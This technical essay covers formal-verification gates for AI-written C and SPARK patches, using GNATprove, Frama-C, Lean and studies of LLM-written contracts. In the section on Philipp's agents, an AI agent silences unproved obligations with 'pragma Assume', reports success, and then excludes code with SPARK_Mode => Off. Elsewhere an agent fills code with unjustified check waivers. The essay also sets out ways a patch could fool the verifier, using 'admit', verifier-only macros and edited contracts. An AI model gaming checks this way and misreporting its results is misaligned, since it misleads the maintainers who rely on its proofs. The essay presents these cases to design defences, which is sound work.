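AdaCore sorts the use of GNATprove into five levels, each building on the one before. According to *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder*, the levels grew out of a collaboration with the defence company Thales, in which teams tried SPARK on existing projects. The table gives an example of each level for `Read_Payload`.

| Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
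| Stone | The code stays within the SPARK subset | No unrestricted pointers |
| Bronze | No reads of uninitialised data, no interference between parameters | A caller can't pass an uninitialised `Dst` |
| Silver | Absence of run-time errors | Every index is in range |
| Gold | Proof of chosen integrity properties | `N` is never more than `Dst'Length` |
| Platinum | Contracts cover all functional requirements | `Dst` receives exactly the payload |

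A gate for out-of-bounds accesses needs the silver level. Silver also covers numeric overflow and division by zero, but not running out of memory, which SPARK does not analyze. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* gives silver as the default target for critical software and describes platinum as seldom worth the effort. The company says solvers typically prove 95 to 98 percent of run-time checks without help.

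A gate has to run GNATprove in the right mode. At bronze, the tool proves nothing about array indexes, so a clean run would not mean that a patch is in bounds. Silver and gold use the same setting but differ in the contracts people have written, so nobody can tell from a successful run alone whether the program has reached gold.

### C code behind a contract

GNATprove doesn't verify C. A project that wants its guarantees for a C function has two options, and both leave something unproved.

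The first is to rewrite the function in SPARK, as above. Code with many pointers needs the most work, because SPARK allows pointers only under strict ownership rules. The remaining C code must also be able to call the new function. A C caller still has only an address and a length, so code outside the proof has to turn them into an Ada array. If the caller gives 64 for a 32-byte buffer, the array has false bounds and every proof about `Read_Payload` rests on a false assumption. This is the same error as the wrong `cap`, but it now occurs where C calls SPARK. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* covers this case in its list of assumptions, which says that callers GNATprove has not analysed must meet the preconditions of the SPARK code they call.

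The second option leaves the function in C and declares it to SPARK with a contract:

```ada
function Read_Payload_C (Pkt : Byte_Array; Len : Integer;
                         Dst : in out Byte_Array; Cap : Integer)
                         return Integer
  with Import, Convention => C, External_Name => "read_payload",
       Side_Effects, Global => null,
       Pre => Len in 1 .. Pkt'Length and Cap in 0 .. Dst'Length;
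```

`Import` and `Convention => C` mark the body as a C function. Ada passes it only the address of each array, so the two lengths must again be passed as separate arguments. GNATprove checks the precondition at every call from SPARK code and would reject a `Cap` of 64 for a 32-byte `Dst`. But whoever writes the declaration has to include that precondition. Without one, GNATprove treats any call as allowed, as AdaCore's *How to Write Subprogram Contracts* warns.

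GNATprove assumes that the C body satisfies this declaration and does not analyze the body itself. Its result is therefore the same for the original `read_payload`, the correct patch and the off-by-one patch, so it is useless as a gate on changes to that body. Compiling the contracts as run-time checks helps a little, because the program can then catch a bad `Cap` before the call. But a postcondition only checks values after the call, and a read past the end of `pkt` may not affect those values.

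NVIDIA, which has published its own process for SPARK development, also explicitly assumes in its *Prerequisites and Assumptions* that non-Ada software obeys the contracts when it calls SPARK code or is called by it. A project could use Frama-C to prove the C body against an ACSL version of the contract, but someone would still have to confirm that the ACSL and SPARK contracts mean the same thing.

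### What "all checks proved" covers

The same kind of gap can occur inside an Ada program. GNATprove analyses only code that the setting `SPARK_Mode` marks as SPARK, and by default nothing is marked. Programmers can turn the setting on for a whole project and off for one function. They often mark a function's declaration as SPARK and its body as `SPARK_Mode => Off`, for example because the body handles network sockets. GNATprove then uses the function's contract to prove its callers and skips the body. If a patch added `SPARK_Mode => Off` to the body of the unpatched `Read_Payload`, the failed index checks would disappear from the results, along with every other check in that body.

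Programmers can also exclude files through the project settings, or tell GNATprove to skip the proof of a single function. If a project sets no default, only the parts that programmers mark count as SPARK, according to AdaCore's *Identifying SPARK Code*, so a programmer who marks a package's declarations but forgets to mark its body leaves the body out of the analysis.

Even when GNATprove has analysed the code and reports no unproved checks, some checks may not have been proved. The sample summary in AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output* covers 2,025 checks and has none in the "unproved" column, but 19 are "justified", which means that a programmer wrote a note in the code stating that the check can't fail or that its failure doesn't matter. Sixteen of the 19 are run-time checks. A wrong justification can also hide later errors, because GNATprove assumes after each check that it succeeded.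 If a programmer justifies the read of `Pkt (K)` and the next line reads `Pkt (K)` again, GNATprove reports the second read as proved.

The statement `pragma Assume` is harder to spot. It tells GNATprove to treat a condition as true without proving it, and the "justified" column doesn't count it. Someone could delete the patch from `Read_Payload` and write this instead:

```ada
pragma Assume (N <= Pkt'Length - 1 and N <= Dst'Length);
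```

The solver would then get the same two facts as before, so all the index checks would pass, even though an attacker's packet would still make those facts false.

So a gate has to look at more than the number of unproved checks. GNATprove's results file also lists the units and functions it analysed, and the gate can compare that list before and after the patch. It can also reject new justifications, new uses of `pragma Assume` and new exclusions unless a person approves them. The checking program for the SPARK track of a programming benchmark already applies similar rules. It rejects `pragma Assume` and `SPARK_Mode => Off`, and fails any run in which GNATprove produced no checks, a mistake the track's creator admits in *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* to having made once.

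### From missing annotations to whole programs

In February 2025, language models were of limited help with SPARK proofs. Cramer and McIntyre (2025), in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, took 16 programs that GNATprove could already prove and created 71 tasks by deleting loop invariants and other hints until the proofs failed. Their tool, Marmaragan, prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to restore the missing hints, ran GNATprove on the results, and in most of the experiments sent the error messages back to the model for another try.

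Marmaragan solved 36 of the tasks, or 50.7 percent. That total combines five experiments, each with up to 12 attempts per task. The best single experiments solved 24, and repeats of them solved 25 and 26. The model solved all 7 tasks that were missing a single assertion, but only 4 of the 16 in which one loop was missing all its hints. The conditions were also easier than they would be for a patch, because the code was correct and the contracts were in place.

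Models have improved a lot since then. In the benchmark with the strict checking program, the model receives a specification and must write the code as well. Qwen3-Coder, a model small enough to run on one desktop graphics card, solved 25 of 26 tasks. The tasks are small, and their reference solutions have about 15 proof obligations each.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write entire security programs in SPARK. Philipp and Cramer both work at the German security company secunet. The agents ran first on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with no visible change in quality. Starting from a published standard or a plain-language description, an agent wrote tests, contracts and code, ran GNATprove and the tests, and used the errors to repair its work. It also had a file of advice on SPARK proofs, which it updated after each project. A human supervisor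 set the direction and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, contracts or proofs.

The finished collection has 77,700 lines of code, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 of its obligations. Philipp aimed for functional correctness in some parts, meaning that the code computes what a mathematical model of the task prescribes. For the other parts, the proof covers only the absence of run-time errors.

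| Software | What GNATprove proved | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | Functional correctness of the SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions, AES encryption and X25519 key exchange; absence of run-time errors elsewhere, including all post-quantum schemes | 34,820 |
| Hash map | Functional correctness | 5,039 |
| TLS 1.3 and Matrix chat client | Absence of run-time errors | 3,496 |
| Certificate authority | Absence of run-time errors; functional correctness of the parsers | 2,696 |
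| IKEv2, for virtual private networks | Absence of run-time errors | 2,039 |
| SSH transport | Absence of run-time errors | 1,190 |

People wrote the hash map and its contracts, so about a tenth of the obligations don't concern AI-written code. The SSH, IKEv2 and Matrix programs are prototypes. Still, agents completed every module they attempted, and network protocols contain many length fields like the one in `read_payload`.

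Two post-quantum schemes, ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, and the SSH prototype together needed about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in model fees. For FrodoKEM alone, Philipp compares about six hours of supervision with the six weeks, or 240 hours, that a junior SPARK developer needed for a similar program and proof. That is a factor of 40, or about 20 after counting review and building the advice file. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, and it rests on one program and one developer.

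Some defects remained after the proofs. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the agent's code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest. GNATprove had proved every obligation, and the code matched the official test values for the smallest size but not those for the larger sizes. In the SSH program, the agent swapped two inputs in the formula for the session keys. The initial handshake with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed. GNATprove also can't show whether a program's running time reveals a secret key, so Philipp checked that with separate measuring tools.

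The two coding errors were functional mistakes, which need other checks, and neither was an out-of-bounds access. This is fairly good news for a gate that certifies only buffer safety, because the proofs ruled out what they were meant to.

The agents' attempts to get around GNATprove are more worrying for a gate. In the first version of ML-KEM, the agent couldn't prove some obligations, so it silenced them with `pragma Assume` and reported success. A person noticed, and Philipp banned the practice in the advice file. The agent then began to exclude code with `SPARK_Mode => Off` in many places. Some exclusions are legitimate, such as those for sockets and random numbers, so Philipp relied on the written rule and human review instead of automating the ban. That works with one attentive supervisor, but a project that receives patches from strangers would need an automatic check, with a person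 deciding on exceptions.

Philipp's agents wrote new programs from written standards, but a maintainer of C code starts from existing code. AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) describes a case closer to the maintainer's. OpenUxAS is a US Air Force research platform for coordinating drones, written in C++. Tony Aiello, a product manager at AdaCore, asked an AI agent to translate one of its services, the Sensor Manager, into SPARK. The agent first wrote tests that covered 98 percent of the original. It then quickly produced about a thousand lines of SPARK that compiled, and fixed several bugs by comparing how the two versions behaved.

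When first asked to reach silver, the agent proved almost nothing and filled the code with justifications for the failed checks. Aiello spent a couple of weeks, part-time, working with it on the causes. The agent had written code with more than ten levels of nesting, including five nested loops, which had to be split into small functions. It had also copied general number types from the C++, so GNATprove had no limits on values that it could use to rule out overflow. Calculations with fractions were hard for the solvers, and SPARK's description of the sine function was too imprecise, so Aiello added a more precise statement that GNATprove accepts without proof.

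The biggest obstacle was an error in the original C++, which could compute a nearly infinite or even negative width for the area a sensor sees. The agent had copied this error. The proof could succeed only after Aiello and the agent chose sensible limits, so the new version deliberately differs from the old one. Aiello reports that the agent later reached silver by itself using a first draft of an advice file, though AdaCore sells SPARK tools and had not yet published the details.

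In a C project, moving to SPARK can turn a one-line fix into the redesign of a component. That may be worthwhile for a parser that has had repeated overruns, but for most patches, a gate will have to verify the C code itself.

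## What a proof gate certifies about a patch

A project that keeps its code in C can build the gate on Frama-C. People control the contract and the verifier's settings, while the code model controls the code and the hints that help the proof along. For `read_payload`, the parts divide like this:

| Part | Who writes it | May a patch change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract of `read_payload` | A person, or a model whose draft a person approves | No |
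| Body of the function | Code model | Yes |
| Loop invariants and assertions | Code model | Yes |
| Contracts of new helper functions | Code model | Yes, if the verifier proves the helper and all its callers |
| Contracts of library functions without source code | A person | No |
| Verifier version, options, memory model, step limit | A person | No |
| List of files and functions to verify | A person | No |

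The gate can let the model write the hints because the verifier has to prove them too. Suppose the model leaves out the length check and adds `n <= len - 1` to the loop invariant instead. The verifier must then prove that this is true when the loop starts, and it can't, because the sender chooses `n`. But ACSL's `admit` keyword adds a condition without proof. The line `//@ admit n <= len - 1;` would stop the verifier from reporting the over-read, so the gate has to reject `admit` and new axioms in a patch, as a SPARK gate rejects `pragma Assume`.

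Frama-C also accepts a library function's contract without proof when the function's source code is unavailable. If a patch could edit the contract of `receive` to state that the result is always between 1 and 64, Frama-C would no longer detect the caller's missing error check.

The contracts of helper functions need less protection. A model that splits a function in two can write the new helper's contract itself, because a contract that is too weak or too strong makes the proof of either the caller or the helper fail. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system, CryptoProver, that works this way. It receives the contracts of a library's public functions and a fixed set of trusted facts, then writes the internal specifications and the proofs without changing the executable code. For one widely used library, this took 11.4 hours and $467 in model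 fees.

When a patch arrives, the gate goes through four steps:

1. It applies the patch to a clean copy of the project and rejects it if it touches a frozen part or adds an unproved assumption. It also rejects code that only the verifier sees. Frama-C defines a macro called `__FRAMAC__`, which a patch could use to show the verifier one loop and the compiler another.
2. It runs the verifier itself, with the project's settings, and ignores any report of success from the model.
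3. It checks that `read_payload` is among the functions analysed, that the results include obligations for its memory accesses, and that every obligation has the verdict "valid".
4. It runs the project's ordinary tests, since the contract leaves most of the function's behaviour open.

Researchers who train or test AI provers use similar rules, because the provers otherwise find shortcuts. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), the prover can't edit the statement it has to prove, and the finished file may use only axioms from an approved list. In one of the paper's two systems, a separate agent writes each statement before the prover sees it. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) applies five checks to each finished proof. Three are mechanical, and the other two look for proofs that pass those three but aren't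 genuine.

### When a contract changes or a proof times out

If a patch changes the body of `read_payload` but not its contract, only that function needs a new proof. But some flaws can't be fixed well without changing the contract. If the function had no `len` parameter, it would have no way to check how much of the packet had arrived, and a useful patch would have to add that parameter. A person would then have to approve a new contract, and more than that one function would need a new proof.

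When a patch changes a function's contract, how much more must be proved depends on the direction of the change. If the patch tightens the precondition of `read_payload` from `len >= 1` to `len >= 2`, the proof of `read_payload` still holds because the function may now assume more, but every caller has to show that at least two bytes arrived. If the patch drops the condition instead, the function needs a new proof and its callers don't. Postconditions work the other way round. The verifier has to prove an added promise, such as `\result <= cap`, for the function's body, while removing a promise may break the proof of any caller that relied on it. If a caller can meet a new precondition only by demanding more from its own callers, they need new proofs too.

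If the solver times out, the gate rejects the patch for the time being. It sends the unproved obligation back to the model, which can add an assertion that breaks the arithmetic into smaller steps, or write simpler code. A maintainer can also raise the time limit, which is safe because a sound solver can't prove a false formula however long it runs.

A model that tries a thousand patches against a test suite has a thousand chances to pass with a bad one, but a sound verifier rejects every patch that violates the contract, no matter how many the model tries. If the verifier has a bug, though, each attempt is another chance for a bad patch to exploit it.

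### Why nobody has to trust the author

George Necula described the principle behind proof gates in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). An untrusted sender supplies machine code with a proof that it obeys the receiver's safety policy. The receiver uses the code and the policy to compute the formula that must be true for the code to be safe, then checks that the proof establishes exactly that formula. If someone tampers with the code in transit, the formula usually changes and the old proof fails the check, but if the proof still passes, the altered code is also safe.

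Necula and Peter Lee had tried the method in 1996 on packet filters, small programs that users load into an operating system to pick out network packets. The policy let a filter read only from the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. Checking a proof took a few milliseconds, and the filter then ran without bounds checks.

The receiver of a proof doesn't need to know how a stranger found it. Finding a proof can take ingenuity, luck or a lot of computing, whereas checking it is routine. Kleppmann's argument for AI-written proofs relies on this difference.

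In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe two theorems their project had stated about a function in the cryptographic toolkit Plonky3. Each theorem sets an upper limit on the function's result. The theorems are about numbers rather than memory, but the logic resembles a bounds check. The files were written in the proof language Lean and contained `sorry`, its placeholder for a missing proof, in place of both proofs. In February 2026 an account run by the AI prover Aleph submitted the proofs, and the project merged them. Lean checks such proofs the same way whether a person or an AI wrote them.

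In a gate built on Frama-C or SPARK, the patch includes hints rather than a finished proof, and the project's own solvers try to complete the proof. The project still doesn't have to trust the patch's author, but it has to trust much more software than Necula's receiver did.

### A small kernel or a long chain of tools

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants. People or models write proofs in them, with as much automation as they like, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the finished proof against fixed rules of logic. If a fault in the automation or in an AI prover produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it.

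Frama-C has no such final check. It parses the C code, the RTE plug-in adds the bounds assertions, and WP turns them into formulas using its memory model. Another tool, Why3, translates the formulas for the solver, which returns a verdict. An error in any of these programs could lead the gate to accept a false obligation. GNATprove has a similar chain that also uses Why3. The solver Z3 alone has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and the verifier normally runs it without generating a proof that another program could check.

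Calling several solvers doesn't by default protect against a wrong answer from one of them, because Frama-C counts an obligation as proved as soon as any solver succeeds. A cautious project could require two to agree, but it would then reject more good patches. It could also check the solvers' answers, as in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), where AI agents build verified checkers so that nobody has to trust the solvers. The project would still have to trust the programs that generate the formulas.

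A Lean proof about software also depends on the tool that translates the program into Lean, because the kernel cannot check C or Rust directly. A mistake in the translation can make a valid proof irrelevant to the original program. Klaus and colleagues used two translators for Rust and mention an independent analysis that found differences between the output of one of them, Hax, and the real behaviour of some Rust code. They therefore used Hax only for simple functions. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* tests the translated program against the original, so this step still has the limits of testing.

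Kernels can have bugs too, and AI models have become good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) responds to two rounds of such bugs in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command rechecks a proof with all of them. Anthropic's Claude models, supervised by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, wrote one of the four, con-leche, and a proof of its consistency. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he had not yet seen an AI agent try, unless asked, to exploit a kernel bug instead of doing the proof, though some people feared that agents would.

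Even a perfect kernel can't check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. The post calls the code an important signal but warns that AI-written Lean needs further tests, which nobody had yet run systematically on those papers.

For a gate on C patches, Frama-C is still the practical choice, because a function like `read_payload` needs only three lines of loop annotations. A proof assistant's kernel gives stronger assurance, but it requires a model of C and a far more detailed proof. AI provers are reducing the work needed to produce those proofs.

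### The argument from the proof to the program

A successful run of the verifier shows that some formulas are true. To get from there to a claim about the patched program, a maintainer needs four premises:

1. The approved contract expresses the bounds property.
2. The verifier accepts a patch only if the property follows from the code and the contract.
3. Every caller meets the precondition.
4. The program that runs matches the one that the verifier analysed.

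Therefore no call to the patched function reads or writes outside its buffers.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. If a maintainer is 95 percent sure of each premise, the chance that at least one is false is at most 20 percent, so the maintainer can be at least 80 percent confident in the conclusion. A longer or more elegant proof wouldn't raise that figure.

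Because the RTE plug-in generates the bounds conditions, reviewers of the contract mainly have to judge whether the precondition is realistic and whether `len` and `cap` describe the intended arrays. They can mistakenly approve a precondition that excludes the attacker's packet. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. Their company sells this kind of work, but their argument is consistent with Lim and colleagues' findings.

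Weakest-precondition theory and years of industrial use both support the claim that the verifier accepts only what logically follows. The main objection is that the theory describes an ideal verifier, and the verifier the gate runs has bugs.

The verifier can check that callers meet the precondition, but only for callers it analyses. *Whose fault is it anyway?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters for machine-written code. The researchers had AI assistants rewrite functions in 19 open-source C projects, 1,020 versions in all, and looked for memory errors after putting the new code back. In one example, a generated function copies data from a pointer that its caller supplies. The first call works, but the surrounding code then sets the pointer to null, a value that points to nothing, and the program fails on the next call. The function is safe if the pointer is valid, but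 this caller breaks that condition. The study covers null pointers, memory leaks and the use of freed memory, but a caller can break a precondition about length in the same way.

A public library is the hardest case, because its maintainers don't know all the callers and can't verify them. They can prove only that every call that meets the precondition stays in bounds, and publishing the precondition doesn't ensure that callers meet it.

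A project can help ensure that the running program matches the analysed one by building its releases from the same source files and settings that the gate used. Even then, the compiler, the hardware or other code in the same process may not behave as the verifier's model assumes.

Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that the patch is correct. Suppose a model adds the right length check but changes the line in the loop to `out[i] = pkt[i]`. Every access stays in bounds and the gate accepts the patch, yet the function now copies the length byte into the message and drops the last byte. A postcondition could rule this out:

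```c
    ensures \forall integer k; 0 <= k < \result ==> out[k] == pkt[k+1];
```

The line requires each copied byte to come from the right position. With it, the gate would reject the shifted copy but still accept a function that always returns -1. A maintainer who merges a patch because it passed under the original contract can therefore describe it as "in bounds under the approved contract", but not as "correct" or "secure".

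### AlphaProof Code, a gate for the Signal protocol

Google DeepMind used the same division of labour on a much larger program in November 2026. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in the Signal app. These properties go far beyond buffer safety and include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a key can't use it to read earlier messages.

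An agent working with people first wrote the specifications in Lean. Human experts reviewed every one, according to DeepMind's account, quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). Other agents then searched for proofs on their own. A proof counted only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification, so an agent couldn't succeed by proving something easier.

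The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in a four-week project. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how 64-bit ARM processors carry out instructions. That is about as much text to review as a medium-sized program, and an error in it could undermine all the proofs.

The agents also audited the finished work and marked about one percent for people to look at again. If that means one percent of the proof, it is about 65,000 lines. People can safely skip proof steps that the kernel has checked, but they still need to read any definition that changes what a theorem means. Here they relied partly on the agents to point out those definitions.

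To test whether the system could tell good code from bad, the researchers put two long-fixed Signal bugs back into a copy of the code. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is much better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents stopped searching. It also shows that the specifications were strict enough to exclude those two bugs. However, the test covered only two bugs, and the researchers knew about both in advance.

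Maintainers can run a simpler version of this test on any contract. Before accepting a patch to `read_payload`, the gate should try to verify the unpatched function with the same contract and loop invariant. The proof should fail at the read of `pkt[i + 1]`. If it succeeds, the contract excludes the inputs that trigger the bug, and a person has to revise it. The gate can then check the off-by-one version, which should fail at the same read. The annotations stay the same each time, so only the length check differs.

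AlphaProof Code also gives unusually strong evidence that the program it analysed is the one that runs. The proofs are about the machine code that the standard Rust compiler produced, so a compiler bug can't make them wrong about that executable. But the executable was a test harness, a small program built around the library. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the harness covered one-to-one messaging rather than all of libsignal. The proofs don't cover group chats or the phone apps.

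DeepMind verified one fixed version, but a gate on patches would have to repeat the affected proofs for every new build, and a one-line source change can alter the machine code in many places. Google described the method as computationally demanding, and Chaudhuri said there was "a long distance to go" before it could cover the world's software. For a small C library, verifying the source with Frama-C and trusting the compiler gives a weaker guarantee but takes far less work.

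### A checked theorem and an official certificate

In aviation, certification means that a public authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, has approved a product. The main standard for software in civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do, and sets 71 objectives for the strictest level. These objectives cover how a company writes requirements, traces them to the code, tests the result and controls changes. The authority then decides whether the company's evidence is good enough.

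A supplement, DO-333, explains how formal proofs can count as part of that evidence. A company may use them in place of some reviews and tests if its method is sound, meaning the method never reports a property as true when it might be false. The company must also state and justify every assumption behind the analysis, and it must still test the software on the target hardware. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs for parts of the A380 under the previous version of the standard, using Caveat, a forerunner of Frama-C.

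A proof that a patch stays in bounds could therefore help meet a few of the 71 objectives. It doesn't show whether the requirements were right or whether the company followed its own procedures. An authority can also approve software without any proof of memory safety, based on reviews and tests. Most open-source projects have no such authority, so their maintainers decide how much to rely on a passing result from the gate.

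## How well language models write contracts and loop invariants

A proof gate needs a contract for every function it covers, and hardly any C code has contracts. In *CASP*, Hertzberg, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2025) searched 25.7 million C files from two public collections and found ACSL annotations in 2,958, about one in 8,700. Of the 1,180 annotated files that needed nothing beyond the standard C libraries, Frama-C could prove only 292 without changes. Most maintainers would have to write contracts from scratch in a notation they have probably never used, so the work a gate requires of them depends on how much of the writing a code model can do.

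In early work, people wrote the contracts. In *VeCoGen*, Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg (2024) gave a model a finished ACSL contract and had it write the code. Their tool generated ten programs at a time, ran Frama-C on them, and sent the errors from a promising one back to the model, for up to ten rounds. It solved 13 of 15 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The researchers left out every problem that needed a loop, partly because loop invariants usually take manual work. They also left out any problem that an expert couldn't specify within three hours, which gives some idea of how long it can take to write a contract by hand.

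To build CASP, Hertzberg and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash try to repair the annotations in the 888 files that had failed, using Frama-C's error messages. It repaired 177 of the files, with up to seven attempts at each. Hertzberg's team then split the verified files into 506 pairs of one function and its contract, and inspected every pair by hand. Other researchers now use the collection to test how well models write contracts.

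### Contracts for small programs

*AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) reports the best published result for ACSL. The tool first analyses how values flow from a function's inputs through its arithmetic and loops to its result. It adds these findings to the prompt, and the model writes the contract and loop annotations. Frama-C checks them, and the tool sends unproved obligations back to the model until everything is proved or progress stops.

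The test set had 604 C programs, 413 of them from CASP. Gemini-3, the strongest of four models, wrote annotations without syntax errors for 98 percent of the programs. Frama-C fully proved 96 percent of those, or about 94 percent of all the programs. Counting all the programs lowers the success rate more for weaker models. Frama-C proved 91 percent of the programs that Grok-4.1 annotated without syntax errors, but a quarter of Grok-4.1's annotations had such errors, so it succeeded on only about two thirds of all the programs.

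Compared with a prompt that contained only the code, the analysis raised the share of full proofs in relative terms by 24.7 percent for Gemini-3 and 51.7 percent for Grok-4.1. The gain for Gemini-3 implies that it fully proved about 77 percent of the programs from the code alone. Programs that combine loops with pointers, as `read_payload` does, were the hardest. Gemini-3 fully proved 77 percent of them with the analysis and 44 percent without it.

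Results also depend on the verifier. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested three models on 303 functions with VeriFast, a C verifier whose contracts must describe memory in more detail. Only 31.4 percent of 2,727 attempts passed.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) is less favourable to models. It compares five ways of annotating the 355 usable files in the researchers' copy of CASP: three models, a Python script that inserts annotations wherever it recognises a pattern, and Frama-C's RTE plug-in. Each had one attempt, with no feedback from the verifier. The researchers concluded that the two rule-based tools were more reliable than the models.

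Their numbers support this for only one of the two tools. On average, WP proved about 99 percent of the obligations for one rule-based tool and 72 percent for the other, but the paper's tables contradict each other on which tool had which score. The models lay in between, with about 94 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, 83 for OLMo 3.1 and 82 for GPT-5.2. The averages come from different numbers of runs, about 113 per solver for the highest score and 205 for the lowest.

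A deeper problem with the comparison is that the RTE plug-in writes no contracts, only the assertions that a contract has to help prove. A precise postcondition adds a proof obligation that can fail, while a trivially true one can't fail in this way. Beg and colleagues found trivial conditions among the models' annotations and warn that proof success doesn't fully capture usefulness.

### How Preguss works through a larger program

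A patch usually belongs to a program with many functions, and a model that reads the whole program at once tends to lose track of the details that matter. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of 1001 LoC*, built a tool called Preguss that divides the work into small tasks:

1. A static analyser, either the RTE plug-in or Eva, puts an assertion before every operation that might cause a run-time error.
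2. Preguss creates one task for each assertion and one for each function call, where the called function's precondition will have to hold. A task includes only the function concerned and the functions it calls. Preguss starts with functions that call no others and works upwards.
3. WP tries to prove the assertion. If it fails, the model receives the unproved obligation and writes preconditions and loop annotations for the function, then postconditions for the functions it calls.
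4. Frama-C checks the new annotations. Preguss discards any loop invariant or postcondition that WP can't prove, but keeps the preconditions and checks them later, at the calls.
5. If the assertion is still unproved after two rounds, Preguss puts it on a list for people to review and treats it as true in later tasks.

A model can use the unproved obligation to find what is missing. In one example, a function searches an array and its precondition requires all `len` elements to be readable, but WP can't prove that reading element `i` is safe. The obligation contains two versions of `len`, one from the start of the function and one from inside the loop, and nothing in it establishes that they are equal. The loop has no `loop assigns` line, so WP assumes the loop may change `len`. Adding `loop assigns i;` completes the proof.

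Wang and colleagues ran Preguss with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, on parts of three open-source projects and on a complete spacecraft control system. They measured human effort by counting the annotations that experts had to add, correct or remove before the proof succeeded, and compared that count with the number of annotations in a proof made by hand.

| Program | Lines of C | Annotations in the proof by hand | Annotations experts changed, in three runs | Reduction in effort |
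|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contiki, encryption module | 544 | 111 | 8 to 15 | 88.9% |
| X509-parser, certificate policies | 1,199 | 251 | 39 to 41 | 84.1% |
| SAMCODE, spacecraft control | 1,280 | 225 | 34 to 59 | 80.6% |
| Atomthreads, scheduler | 1,451 | not finished | not finished | not known |

The two programs of over a thousand lines with complete results therefore show reductions of 80.6 and 84.1 percent, while the 88.9 percent reduction comes from a program half that size. These figures don't measure hours of work, and one difficult precondition can take an expert longer than twenty simple ones. The baseline for X509-parser also inflates the reduction, because the handwritten proof contains many annotations that the verification didn't need. On Atomthreads, which uses linked lists, Preguss proved 78 percent of its tasks, but the experts couldn't finish the rest within five working days.

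Even with these reservations, the results are encouraging. Each of the three completed programs took on average under three hours and less than four dollars in model fees. In the spacecraft software, the assertions left for people revealed six errors, which the developers confirmed. In one case, a function filled an array with received data only if the expected amount had arrived, and returned 0 otherwise. Its caller read the array without checking the return value. The model had correctly written a postcondition that the array is initialised if the function returns 1, which led the researchers to the missing check.

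Dividing up the work seems to have helped Preguss more than the verifier's feedback did. Preguss proved more than 83 percent of its tasks on each of the three programs without that feedback or the correction of syntax errors, compared with 87 to 95 percent for the full version.

Preguss succeeded at least once in three runs on 46 of 51 small test programs. The five failures all involved loops or arrays that needed complicated invariants. A bounds proof often needs only a simple invariant, such as `0 <= i <= n` for `read_payload`.

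### What a "fully proved" rate counts

A program counts as fully proved if the code satisfies its annotations, even if they specify almost nothing. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java methods that had passed a verifier, most of them written by models. Of these, 22.7 percent had no postcondition, and 1,888 outputs contained no annotations at all. One combination of model and prompt verified 255 benchmark programs by returning them all without annotations.

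The researchers then tested the specifications against known inputs and results. Only 35.6 percent of them both accepted at least three quarters of the correct results and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. This test is approximate, since it agreed with human raters on 67 of 100 specifications. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes reporting the verifier's acceptance separately from whether the specification captures what people intended.

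A missing postcondition is less serious for a gate that covers only buffer safety, because `-wp-rte` generates the bounds assertions. But a proof rate measured without those assertions is not evidence of buffer safety. AutoSpec, an earlier tool for writing ACSL, proved 12 of 18 array programs in its developers' tests, which assumed memory access was safe. When Wang and colleagues required a proof of safe access, it proved only one. AutoSpec writes loop invariants before preconditions, so an invariant stating that the array is readable has no precondition to support it, and the tool discards it.

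Preconditions that exclude too much are a bigger danger. Misu and colleagues also tested Houdini, an older tool that doesn't use a language model but generates many candidate annotations from templates and removes those that the verifier refutes. It had the best proof rate in the comparison, 94 percent on one benchmark and 67 percent on the other. But the verifier assumes preconditions are true and never refutes them, so contradictory ones accumulated. In 90.7 percent of the verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input, so those proofs were worthless even though they were valid.

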